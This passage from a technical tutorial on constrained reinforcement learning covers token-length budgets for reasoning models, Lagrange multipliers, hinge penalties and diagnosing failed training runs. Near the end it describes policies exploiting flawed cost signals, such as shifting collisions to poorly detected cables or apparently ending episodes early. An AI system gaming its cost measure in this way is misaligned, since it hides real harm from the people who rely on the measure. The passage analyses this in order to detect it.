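One likely reason is that the budget applies to the average over the training questions, and the benchmarks contain a different mix. At a budget of 2,000 tokens, answers averaged 1,556 tokens on MATH and 1,869 on Minerva, but 2,448 on OlympiadBench and 3,976 on AIME. The overall figure gives AIME's 30 questions as much weight as MATH's far larger set.

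The cut-off can also make the average answer longer in testing than in training. Training stopped answers at 4,000 tokens, but the tests allowed 32,000. Suppose 95% of answers average 1,895 tokens and the rest reach the training cut-off. The training average is then 2,000. If that 5% run to an average of 14,000 tokens in the test, the overall average rises to 2,500, although the model has not changed.

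Liu and colleagues do not separate these causes. Li and colleagues used nearly the same cut-off, about 32,000 tokens, in training and testing, and their results suggest that the questions alone can affect the average length. With a target of 4,000 tokens, their 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 5,873 on competition maths but 3,064 on two general-knowledge benchmarks. A designer who needs a certain average length in use should therefore train on questions similar to those users will ask and check the length with the cut-off users will have.

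### Limiting the loss of accuracy instead

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, swap the objective and the limit. Their method, PALU, makes answers as short as possible while accuracy on each training question stays at or above a floor C. The Lagrangian, which training now minimises, is

L + λ(C − R)

where L is the maximum length allowed for that question and R the share of correct answers. The multiplier should rise when accuracy is too low, but Gao and colleagues consider gradual updates too slow and too hard to tune for language models. PALU replaces them with a switch. If the share of correct answers in the previous pass through the data was at least 80%, the program lowers the question's maximum length. Otherwise it resets the maximum to 16,000 tokens.

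The size of each cut depends on how much the correct answers vary in length. In the main experiment, the cut equals the length of the longest correct answer minus the median length of the correct answers. Suppose seven of eight answers are correct, and the longest of those has 5,000 tokens and the median is 2,600. The maximum then drops by 2,400 tokens, from 16,000 to 13,600. If only six of eight (75%) are correct the next time, the maximum returns to 16,000.

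On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, PALU reduced the average answer length on five benchmarks from 10,280 tokens to 3,537, and accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.2%. Early in training, accuracy rose as answers got shorter, which means that much of the original length was redundant. Later, shorter answers tended to come with lower accuracy. LACONIC reduced the same base model's average answer length to 2,914 tokens, and accuracy fell by 2.1 points, but the two results are hard to compare because the benchmarks and the amount of training differed.

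PALU suits a designer who knows what accuracy is acceptable but not how many tokens it takes. With a fixed hinge, the designer must choose a suitable length in advance. Gao and colleagues also tried DAPO's hinge with a target of 8,000 tokens, but it did not shorten the small model's answers to science questions, which already averaged about 6,500 tokens. PALU's disadvantage is that nobody can know the final length beforehand. PALU also needs correct answers to vary in length. If they were all equally long, lowering the maximum by one token could reduce accuracy from 100% to zero.

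### Penalising short answers too

Sometimes each answer has its own deadline, and a model that stops early wastes time it could have used. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, put the budget in the prompt and insert markers into the answer at every eighth of the budget, so the model can track how much is left. Their reward gives 0.7 for correctness, 0.15 for the right format and up to 0.15 for length. The length part is 0.15 times

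max(0, 1 − γ((B − L)/B)²)

with γ = 1 below the budget and γ = 16 above it. Unlike a hinge, this penalty is zero only when the length equals the budget exactly. For a budget of 2,000:

| Length | Length reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.113 | 0.038 |
| 1,500 | 0.141 | 0.009 |
| 2,000 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 2,250 | 0.113 | 0.038 |
| 2,500 or more | 0 | 0.150 |

Correctness is worth more than the whole length reward, so a correct answer that exceeds the budget still scores higher than a wrong one of the right length. But the penalty is flat beyond 2,500 tokens, so making a 5,000-token answer slightly shorter doesn't improve its reward. Wen and colleagues start with a budget of 6,000 tokens and lower it in stages, because they expect complete answers to be harder to write within a tight budget. After the first stage, only 47.0% of answers finished within a budget of 2,000 tokens. After training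 had reached that budget, 86.8% did, and accuracy had risen from 79.6% to 83.6%.

The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) argues against exact length targets because a model can fill the budget with repetition. BudgetThinker's penalty is mild below the budget, which gives a model less reason to do this. An answer that stops at three quarters of the budget loses less than 0.01. But a model that has already solved the problem still gains slightly by writing more, whereas a hinge penalty would never reward the extra length.

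## Signs of trouble in a training run and what to change

A token budget that holds in training can fail in testing, and the average length during training gives no hint of it. Most other failures of hinges and multipliers do leave a trace, provided the program logs more than average reward and average cost. After each update, and for each training run separately, it should record:

- the average cost with its standard error (the standard deviation of the episode costs divided by the square root of the number of episodes);
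- a running total of the breaches, max(0, C − d);
- the multiplier, or for a hinge the share of updates with the penalty on;
- the reward before any penalty;
- the length of the episodes and the cost of the worst tenth of them;
- the cost critic's predictions beside the costs that followed.

Replaying the multiplier's updates from the logged costs should also reproduce its logged values. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) did this and matched them to within a millionth. A mismatch would suggest a wrong sign, wrong units or stale measurements. The same logs show why some multipliers change slowly. The experiments used Adam, which rescales each gradient, so the first step is the same size whether the cost exceeds its limit by 1 or 100. At a learning rate of 0.035, the multiplier moved by less than 0.046 per round, so rising from 0 to 5 would take more than 100 rounds.

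| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost levels off above the limit | Hinge weight below the correct price, or barely above it with noisy batches | Is the penalty on in every update, or only in most? | Raise the weight; use more episodes per batch |
| Cost levels off below the limit, reward is mediocre | Hinge weight far above the correct price | Is the penalty on in only a few updates? | Lower the weight; use more episodes per batch |
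| Multiplier climbs without end | No policy can meet the limit, or training has not found one | Train on cost alone and note the lowest cost | Loosen the limit, add slack or teach the safe skill first |
| Cost and multiplier swing regularly | Multiplier too fast for the policy | Does the multiplier peak as cost falls through the limit? | Smaller step, PID control or an augmented Lagrangian |
| Multiplier sits at its cap, cost above the limit | Cap below the correct price | Continue briefly with twice the cap | Raise the cap or accept a looser limit |
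| Reward collapses, cost is near zero | Weight too large, or too large too early | Restart from an earlier policy with a tenth of the weight | Lower the weight or the policy's learning rate; raise the weight in stages |
| Average is safe, some runs are not | Averaging over runs, updates or episodes | Plot each run and the worst episodes | Tighter training limit, or a limit on the tail |
| Logged cost falls, real harm does not | Faulty cost signal | Have people score a sample of episodes | Repair the signal and retrain |

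### Cost that settles on the wrong side of the limit

If cost stays above the limit, the penalty weight is usually too low. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) trained a controller to follow demand while keeping two temperatures within limits. Fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2 left high violation costs, and a learned multiplier had the lowest violation rate.

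A hinge can also miss the limit even when its weight is high enough, because the exact-penalty theorem assumes that the true average cost is known. Suppose the limit is 25, episode costs have a standard deviation of 20 and each batch has 30 episodes. The measured average then has a standard deviation of s = 20/√30 ≈ 3.65. When the true cost is near the limit, whether a batch's average exceeds 25 and switches the penalty on is a matter of chance.

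One more unit of cost brings λ* of extra reward. It loses κ, but only in batches with the penalty on. The policy therefore settles where the two balance on average:

κ P(measured cost > d) = λ*

If the noise follows a bell curve, the true cost at that point is

C = d + s Φ⁻¹(λ*/κ)

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. The table gives the result for several weights:

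| Weight | Share of batches with the penalty on | Cost, 30 episodes per batch | Cost, 120 episodes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the correct price | 10% | 20.3 | 22.7 |
| 4 times | 25% | 22.5 | 23.8 |
| 2 times | 50% | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 1.1 times | 91% | 29.9 | 27.4 |

When cost estimates are noisy, a hinge weight of twice the optimal multiplier puts the cost exactly at the limit. Larger weights make the policy too cautious, although they would not change the optimum without noise. At 1.1 times the optimal multiplier, the policy exceeds the limit by almost 5, even though the theorem's condition is met. Using four times as many episodes per batch halves the error in either direction. Dual ascent avoids this error as long as the multiplier stays above zero, because it sums the signed differences between the estimated cost and the limit, so noise above and below cancels out.

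The calculation assumes that the price is constant over this range of costs. In SPEED, the price rises from 4 to 6 as the limit falls from 3 to 2, and this variation would keep the policy closer to the limit. The calculation also assumes that the error in the measured cost is independent of the error in the gradient, which is false if both come from the same batch.

### Biased penalty gradients

Two Routes shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose 40% of trips go by B, each batch has ten trips, and the penalty comes on when five or more of them go by B. These batches also overestimate how much cost the policy would save by taking B less often. The penalty's average push is then 41% stronger than it would be if the errors were independent. If a critic predicts the average cost of 4 and the program subtracts it, the excess drops to 14%. With 1,000 trips per batch and no critic, it is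 about 3%.

A squared hinge has a similar problem. Its gradient is 2κ max(0, g) ∇C, so the program has to estimate both the excess g and the cost gradient ∇C. When the two estimates have correlated errors, the average of their product differs from the product of their averages. One solution is to collect a separate batch for each estimate, which takes more episodes.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, keep the single batch and bound the bias instead. Their policy has to visit as wide a range of states and actions as possible while staying within a limit. From each batch, the program estimates how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. It uses this estimate to turn the squared hinge into an artificial reward for every state and action, and then applies the ordinary policy gradient. With B episodes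 of H steps, the bias is at most

D₁ γᴴ + D₂/√B

The first term comes from cutting episodes off after H steps, and the second from estimating the visits. D₂ does not depend on the batch size, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves the second term. But D₂ grows with the penalty weight, so too large a weight also increases this bias. The full guarantee requires a batch size proportional to 1/ε⁴ for a target error of ε, so halving the error takes 16 times as many episodes. Wolf and colleagues consider this requirement conservative, and their experiments support this view.

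### Estimating the correct price

The noise calculation also lets us estimate the correct Lagrange multiplier from a single hinge run. Once the run has settled, the multiplier is roughly the weight times the fraction of updates in which the penalty is on. With a weight of 20 and the penalty on in 15% of updates, the multiplier is about 3. In SPEED with a weight of 6 and small steps, the speed rises twice as fast below the limit as it falls above it, so the penalty is on two thirds of the time and the estimate is 6 × 2/3 = 4, which is the correct multiplier. If the penalty is on in every update, the multiplier may be anything above the weight.

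In a run with a multiplier, the multiplier's average over the last part of training serves the same purpose. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) notes that a fixed step size always leaves some error in this average, though in its experiments the multiplier settled close to the optimum. In Two Routes, the multipliers 0.7, 1.3, 0.9, 1.5 and 1.1 average 1.1, and the correct value is 1.

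Two runs at different limits give the Lagrange multiplier directly, as the extra reward per unit increase in the limited quantity. For SPEED, raising the limit from 2 to 4 raises the reward from 16 to 24, so the multiplier is (24 − 16)/2 = 4. If chance shifts each reward by about 1, using limits 10 apart leaves an error of about 0.14 in the multiplier.

A multiplier estimated for one limit does not carry over to another. In the sweep by Spoor and colleagues, the multiplier needed on PointGoal was 2.31 at a limit of 25 and 4.67 at a limit of 10. Their program rescales the cost gradient, so these values are not in units of reward per unit of cost and would not fit a program without the rescaling. Bisection needs far fewer runs than the 250 per task in their sweep. If the multiplier lies between 0.1 and 10, four runs of bisection on a log scale narrow it to within a factor of 1.33, provided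 that cost falls steadily as the multiplier rises.

A hinge weight or a cap needs only an upper bound on the price. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, derive one from a policy that stays below the limit by a margin δ. At the correct price, that policy's Lagrangian is its reward plus at least λ*δ, and it cannot exceed the best permitted reward. If R₀ is the reward without any limit and R_safe that of the safe policy, then

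λ* ≤ (R₀ − R_safe)/δ

In SPEED, a speed of 1 gives a reward of 9 and is 2 below the limit, so the optimal Lagrange multiplier is at most (25 − 9)/2 = 8. This bound assumes a zero duality gap and takes only two training runs to compute.

### Multipliers that climb, stick or swing

If no policy can meet the limit, every update increases the multiplier. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the multiplier on an unmet constraint kept growing until the critic's loss diverged and performance collapsed. A limit of zero makes this failure more likely, because the excess is never negative and the multiplier can't decrease. When *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the usual Safety Gym limit from 25 to 0, the Lagrangian methods trained unstably and failed to earn a reasonable reward.

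The limit may also be achievable but hard to learn. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a multiplier can become very large while the policy is still discovering the required behaviour. It therefore passes the multipliers through a softmax, which turns any set of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and reserves one weight for the reward. This bounds the size of the updates, but the weight on reward still shrinks towards zero if the policy keeps failing to meet the limit.

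*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) describes another remedy, resilient constrained learning, which loosens the limit by a slack u and charges for it. With a charge of (β/2)u², the multiplier's update becomes

new λ = max(0, λ + η(g − λ/β))

Suppose the limit is 25 but no policy can get below 30. With β = 2, the multiplier stops rising at 10, where λ/β equals the remaining excess of 5. The disadvantage is that achievable limits loosen too. With the best slack, the penalty becomes a squared hinge of weight β/2, so in SPEED with β = 20 the robot settles at 3.18, as it did under a squared hinge of weight 10.

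Capping the multiplier also stops it from climbing, but has a similar drawback. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) shows that capping multipliers amounts to loosening the limits that would need a higher multiplier. In SPEED, a cap of 2 has the same effect as raising the limit from 3 to 4. A flat multiplier therefore doesn't prove that training has converged. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that clipping can hold the multiplier constant while the cost signal is still pushing it to change.

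*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the multiplier's cap by testing eight fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000. The cap is the largest value up to which the policy keeps more than 75% of its unpenalised reward. On average, the multiplier then peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap, so the cap rarely interfered. However, because this rule considers only reward, the cap may be lower than the multiplier needed to enforce the limit.

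When the cost and multiplier swing regularly, the multiplier rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks as the cost falls through the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaks. Stooke and colleagues identify this delay as characteristic of integral control. Swings caused by noisy batches don't follow this pattern. Ji and colleagues warn that, with a PID rule, too large a proportional gain can also make the multiplier oscillate.

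### Reward collapse

A penalty weight that is too large can stop a policy from learning the task. Suppose a model scores 1 for a correct answer, −κ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If it starts out right 30% of the time, answering is worth 0.3 − 0.7κ on average, so declining is better whenever κ is above 0.43. Once the model declines 999 questions in 1,000, it rarely produces an answer it could learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) maps the settings that lead to this collapse. In some of these settings, the policy did not reach half the best possible score within the longest training time tested. A designer can start with a low penalty and raise it as accuracy improves.

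In navigation, the equivalent is a robot that stays safe but makes no progress. *Effective Reward Specification* describes this behaviour as very hard to escape without breaking a constraint along the way. Adding another constraint that required the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes gave it an incentive to pass through the unsafe region. The final policy met all the constraints and completed the task.

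Sometimes the weight is right and the policy's learning rate is too high for it. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car with PPO-Lagrangian at fixed multipliers. A learning rate of 0.0006 worked better at a multiplier of 1, and 0.0003 at a multiplier of 5. The reason is that the multiplier scales the curvature of the cost. If the gradients of reward and cost change at rates of at most L_R and L_C, their analysis suggests a learning rate of

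1 / (2(L_R + λL_C))

which falls as λ grows. The derivation assumes a strongly convex problem, which a neural network does not provide. In tests on four tasks, the adaptive rates did as well as constant ones or better, and training was more stable.

A slow run can also look like a collapse. In a grid world, Wolf and colleagues varied the weight of a squared hinge penalty from 0.005 to 100. All weights large enough to enforce the limit gave nearly the same final results, but training took about 5,000 rounds with a weight of 1 and 10,000 with a weight of 100. Someone who stopped both runs at 5,000 rounds would wrongly conclude that the larger weight had ruined the policy.

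### Safe averages, unsafe runs and safety margins

Averaging over updates can hide frequent breaches. If the limit is 25 and the cost alternates between 35 and 15, the average is exactly 25, yet half of the policies are 10 over the limit. The running total of breaches reveals this because costs below the limit add nothing to it. In the last 1,000 rounds of the grid-world experiment, Wolf and colleagues found that 92% of the policies trained with their penalty were at most 0.01 over the limit. With a multiplier that swung around the limit, 51% were, so the final policy had roughly an even chance of meeting that standard.

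Averaging over runs has the same effect. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers with a multiplier, and its final pendulum controllers averaged a 43% violation rate, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. That spread is possible only if some runs were almost entirely safe and others mostly unsafe. The best saved versions had a rate of 8%, so reporting only those would have hidden the problem.

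One remedy is to train with a tighter limit than the real one, which Spoor and colleagues raise as an open question. Their results help estimate how much tighter it should be. On PointButton with a limit of 25, the ten PID runs had an average cost of 24.9 and a standard deviation of 8.4. If costs follow a bell curve, about half of such runs break the limit. To bring 90% of them below 25 with the same spread, the average would have to fall to 25 − 1.28 × 8.4 ≈ 14.2. The PID runs trained with a limit of 10 averaged close to that, at 15.6, with a smaller standard deviation of 4.3, so nearly all would have met a limit of 25. Their reward was 3.8, compared with 5.4 for the runs trained with a limit of 25.

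For a small margin, the lost reward is about the correct price times the margin.

Ramirez and colleagues caution that a model can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new examples, so the final check needs fresh episodes. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 20, the average over 30 test episodes has to be below 19 to show with 95% confidence that the true average cost is below 25. With 400 episodes, an average of 23.4 is enough. The test should run the policy exactly as the designer will deploy it. Many programs sample actions at random during training and take the average action afterwards, which can change the cost.

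### Errors in the cost critic and the cost signal

When a penalty is applied to the cost critic's predictions, bias in the critic shifts the limit. For example, if the critic predicts half the true cost, a limit of 0.1 in effect becomes 0.2. Critic bias cannot shift the limit in PPO-Lagrangian.

Critics predict cost least accurately where it is rare. At a limit of one unsafe step per episode, a batch of 30 episodes contains only about 30 unsafe steps for the critic to learn from. *SafeDreamer* (2023) attributes the weak results of Lagrangian methods at low limits to such errors. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark, adds that costs become harder to approximate for robots with many joints. Comparing predicted with actual costs, separately for states near and far from a hazard, shows where the critic is inaccurate.

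An error in the cost signal is more dangerous because it affects every curve in the log. Suppose a detector catches 90% of collisions with walls and 20% of collisions with cables. If the two kinds are equally common, it catches 55% of all collisions, and a measured cost of 25 means about 45 real collisions. But the average penalty is 0.9λ for hitting a wall and only 0.2λ for hitting a cable, so the policy has an incentive to hit cables instead of walls. If it shifts completely, a measured cost of 25 means 125 real collisions. Testing the detector before training would not reveal this, because the mix of collisions changes during training.

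Episodes that end early can make a policy look safer than it is. A robot that is unsafe on 10% of its steps has a cost of 100 over 1,000 steps, but only 10 if the episode stops after 100. In *Learning When to Act*, the best saved controllers for balancing a pole on a cart had almost no violations, but the final ones often ended their episodes early, a failure that the constraint signal did not capture. It is unclear from the violation rates whether these controllers had learned to exploit early endings or simply failed. Logging episode length or cost per step reveals the problem in either case.

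Adding a second signal to the multiplier's update helps only if the signal is large enough to affect the multiplier. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* added a vision-language model's estimate of danger. Over 189 runs, the added term never exceeded 0.0049 per round, about a tenth of the largest total change at the lower learning rate. The paper acknowledges that the term had a negligible effect on the multiplier, so the reported safety gains must have come from something else.

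### Breaches during training

A final policy with a cost of 20 may have had a cost of 200 for most of its training. A multiplier that starts at zero rises only when the policy exceeds the limit. For it to reach the correct value λ* with step size η, the excesses across updates must add up to at least λ*/η, which is 40 when λ* is 2 and η is 0.05. If each update averages the cost over 30 episodes and cost counts unsafe steps, the robot has to take at least 1,200 unsafe steps beyond its allowance before the multiplier is high enough.

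Early in training, the power-plant controller followed demand closely but broke the temperature limits, and it stayed within them only after the multipliers had risen. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) concludes that Lagrangian training may be unsuitable where safety during training is crucial, because the current multiplier may produce an unsafe policy at any point.

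Starting the multiplier near an estimate of its correct value shortens the unsafe phase, though Ji and colleagues note that starting too high can keep the policy from completing its task. In a simpler setting, where a program picks one of several ready-made controllers for each episode, Pandit and colleagues avoid accumulating the excess. Before each choice, the program computes the smallest weight that meets the limit according to its current estimates. On a simulated quadrotor and a building's climate control, the total of all breaches was six to nine times smaller than with methods that keep a running total of the excess. The program still has to learn its estimates by trying the controllers, so some breaches remain.

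If even a few violations are unacceptable, the designer can train in simulation or have a separate safety check replace dangerous actions before the system carries them out. *Learning When to Act* compares its multiplier with such a check. On a simulated quadrotor, the best controllers trained with the multiplier had a violation rate of 35%, against a target of 1%, while the check allowed no violations. The check's guarantee depends on how accurately it predicts which actions are dangerous.
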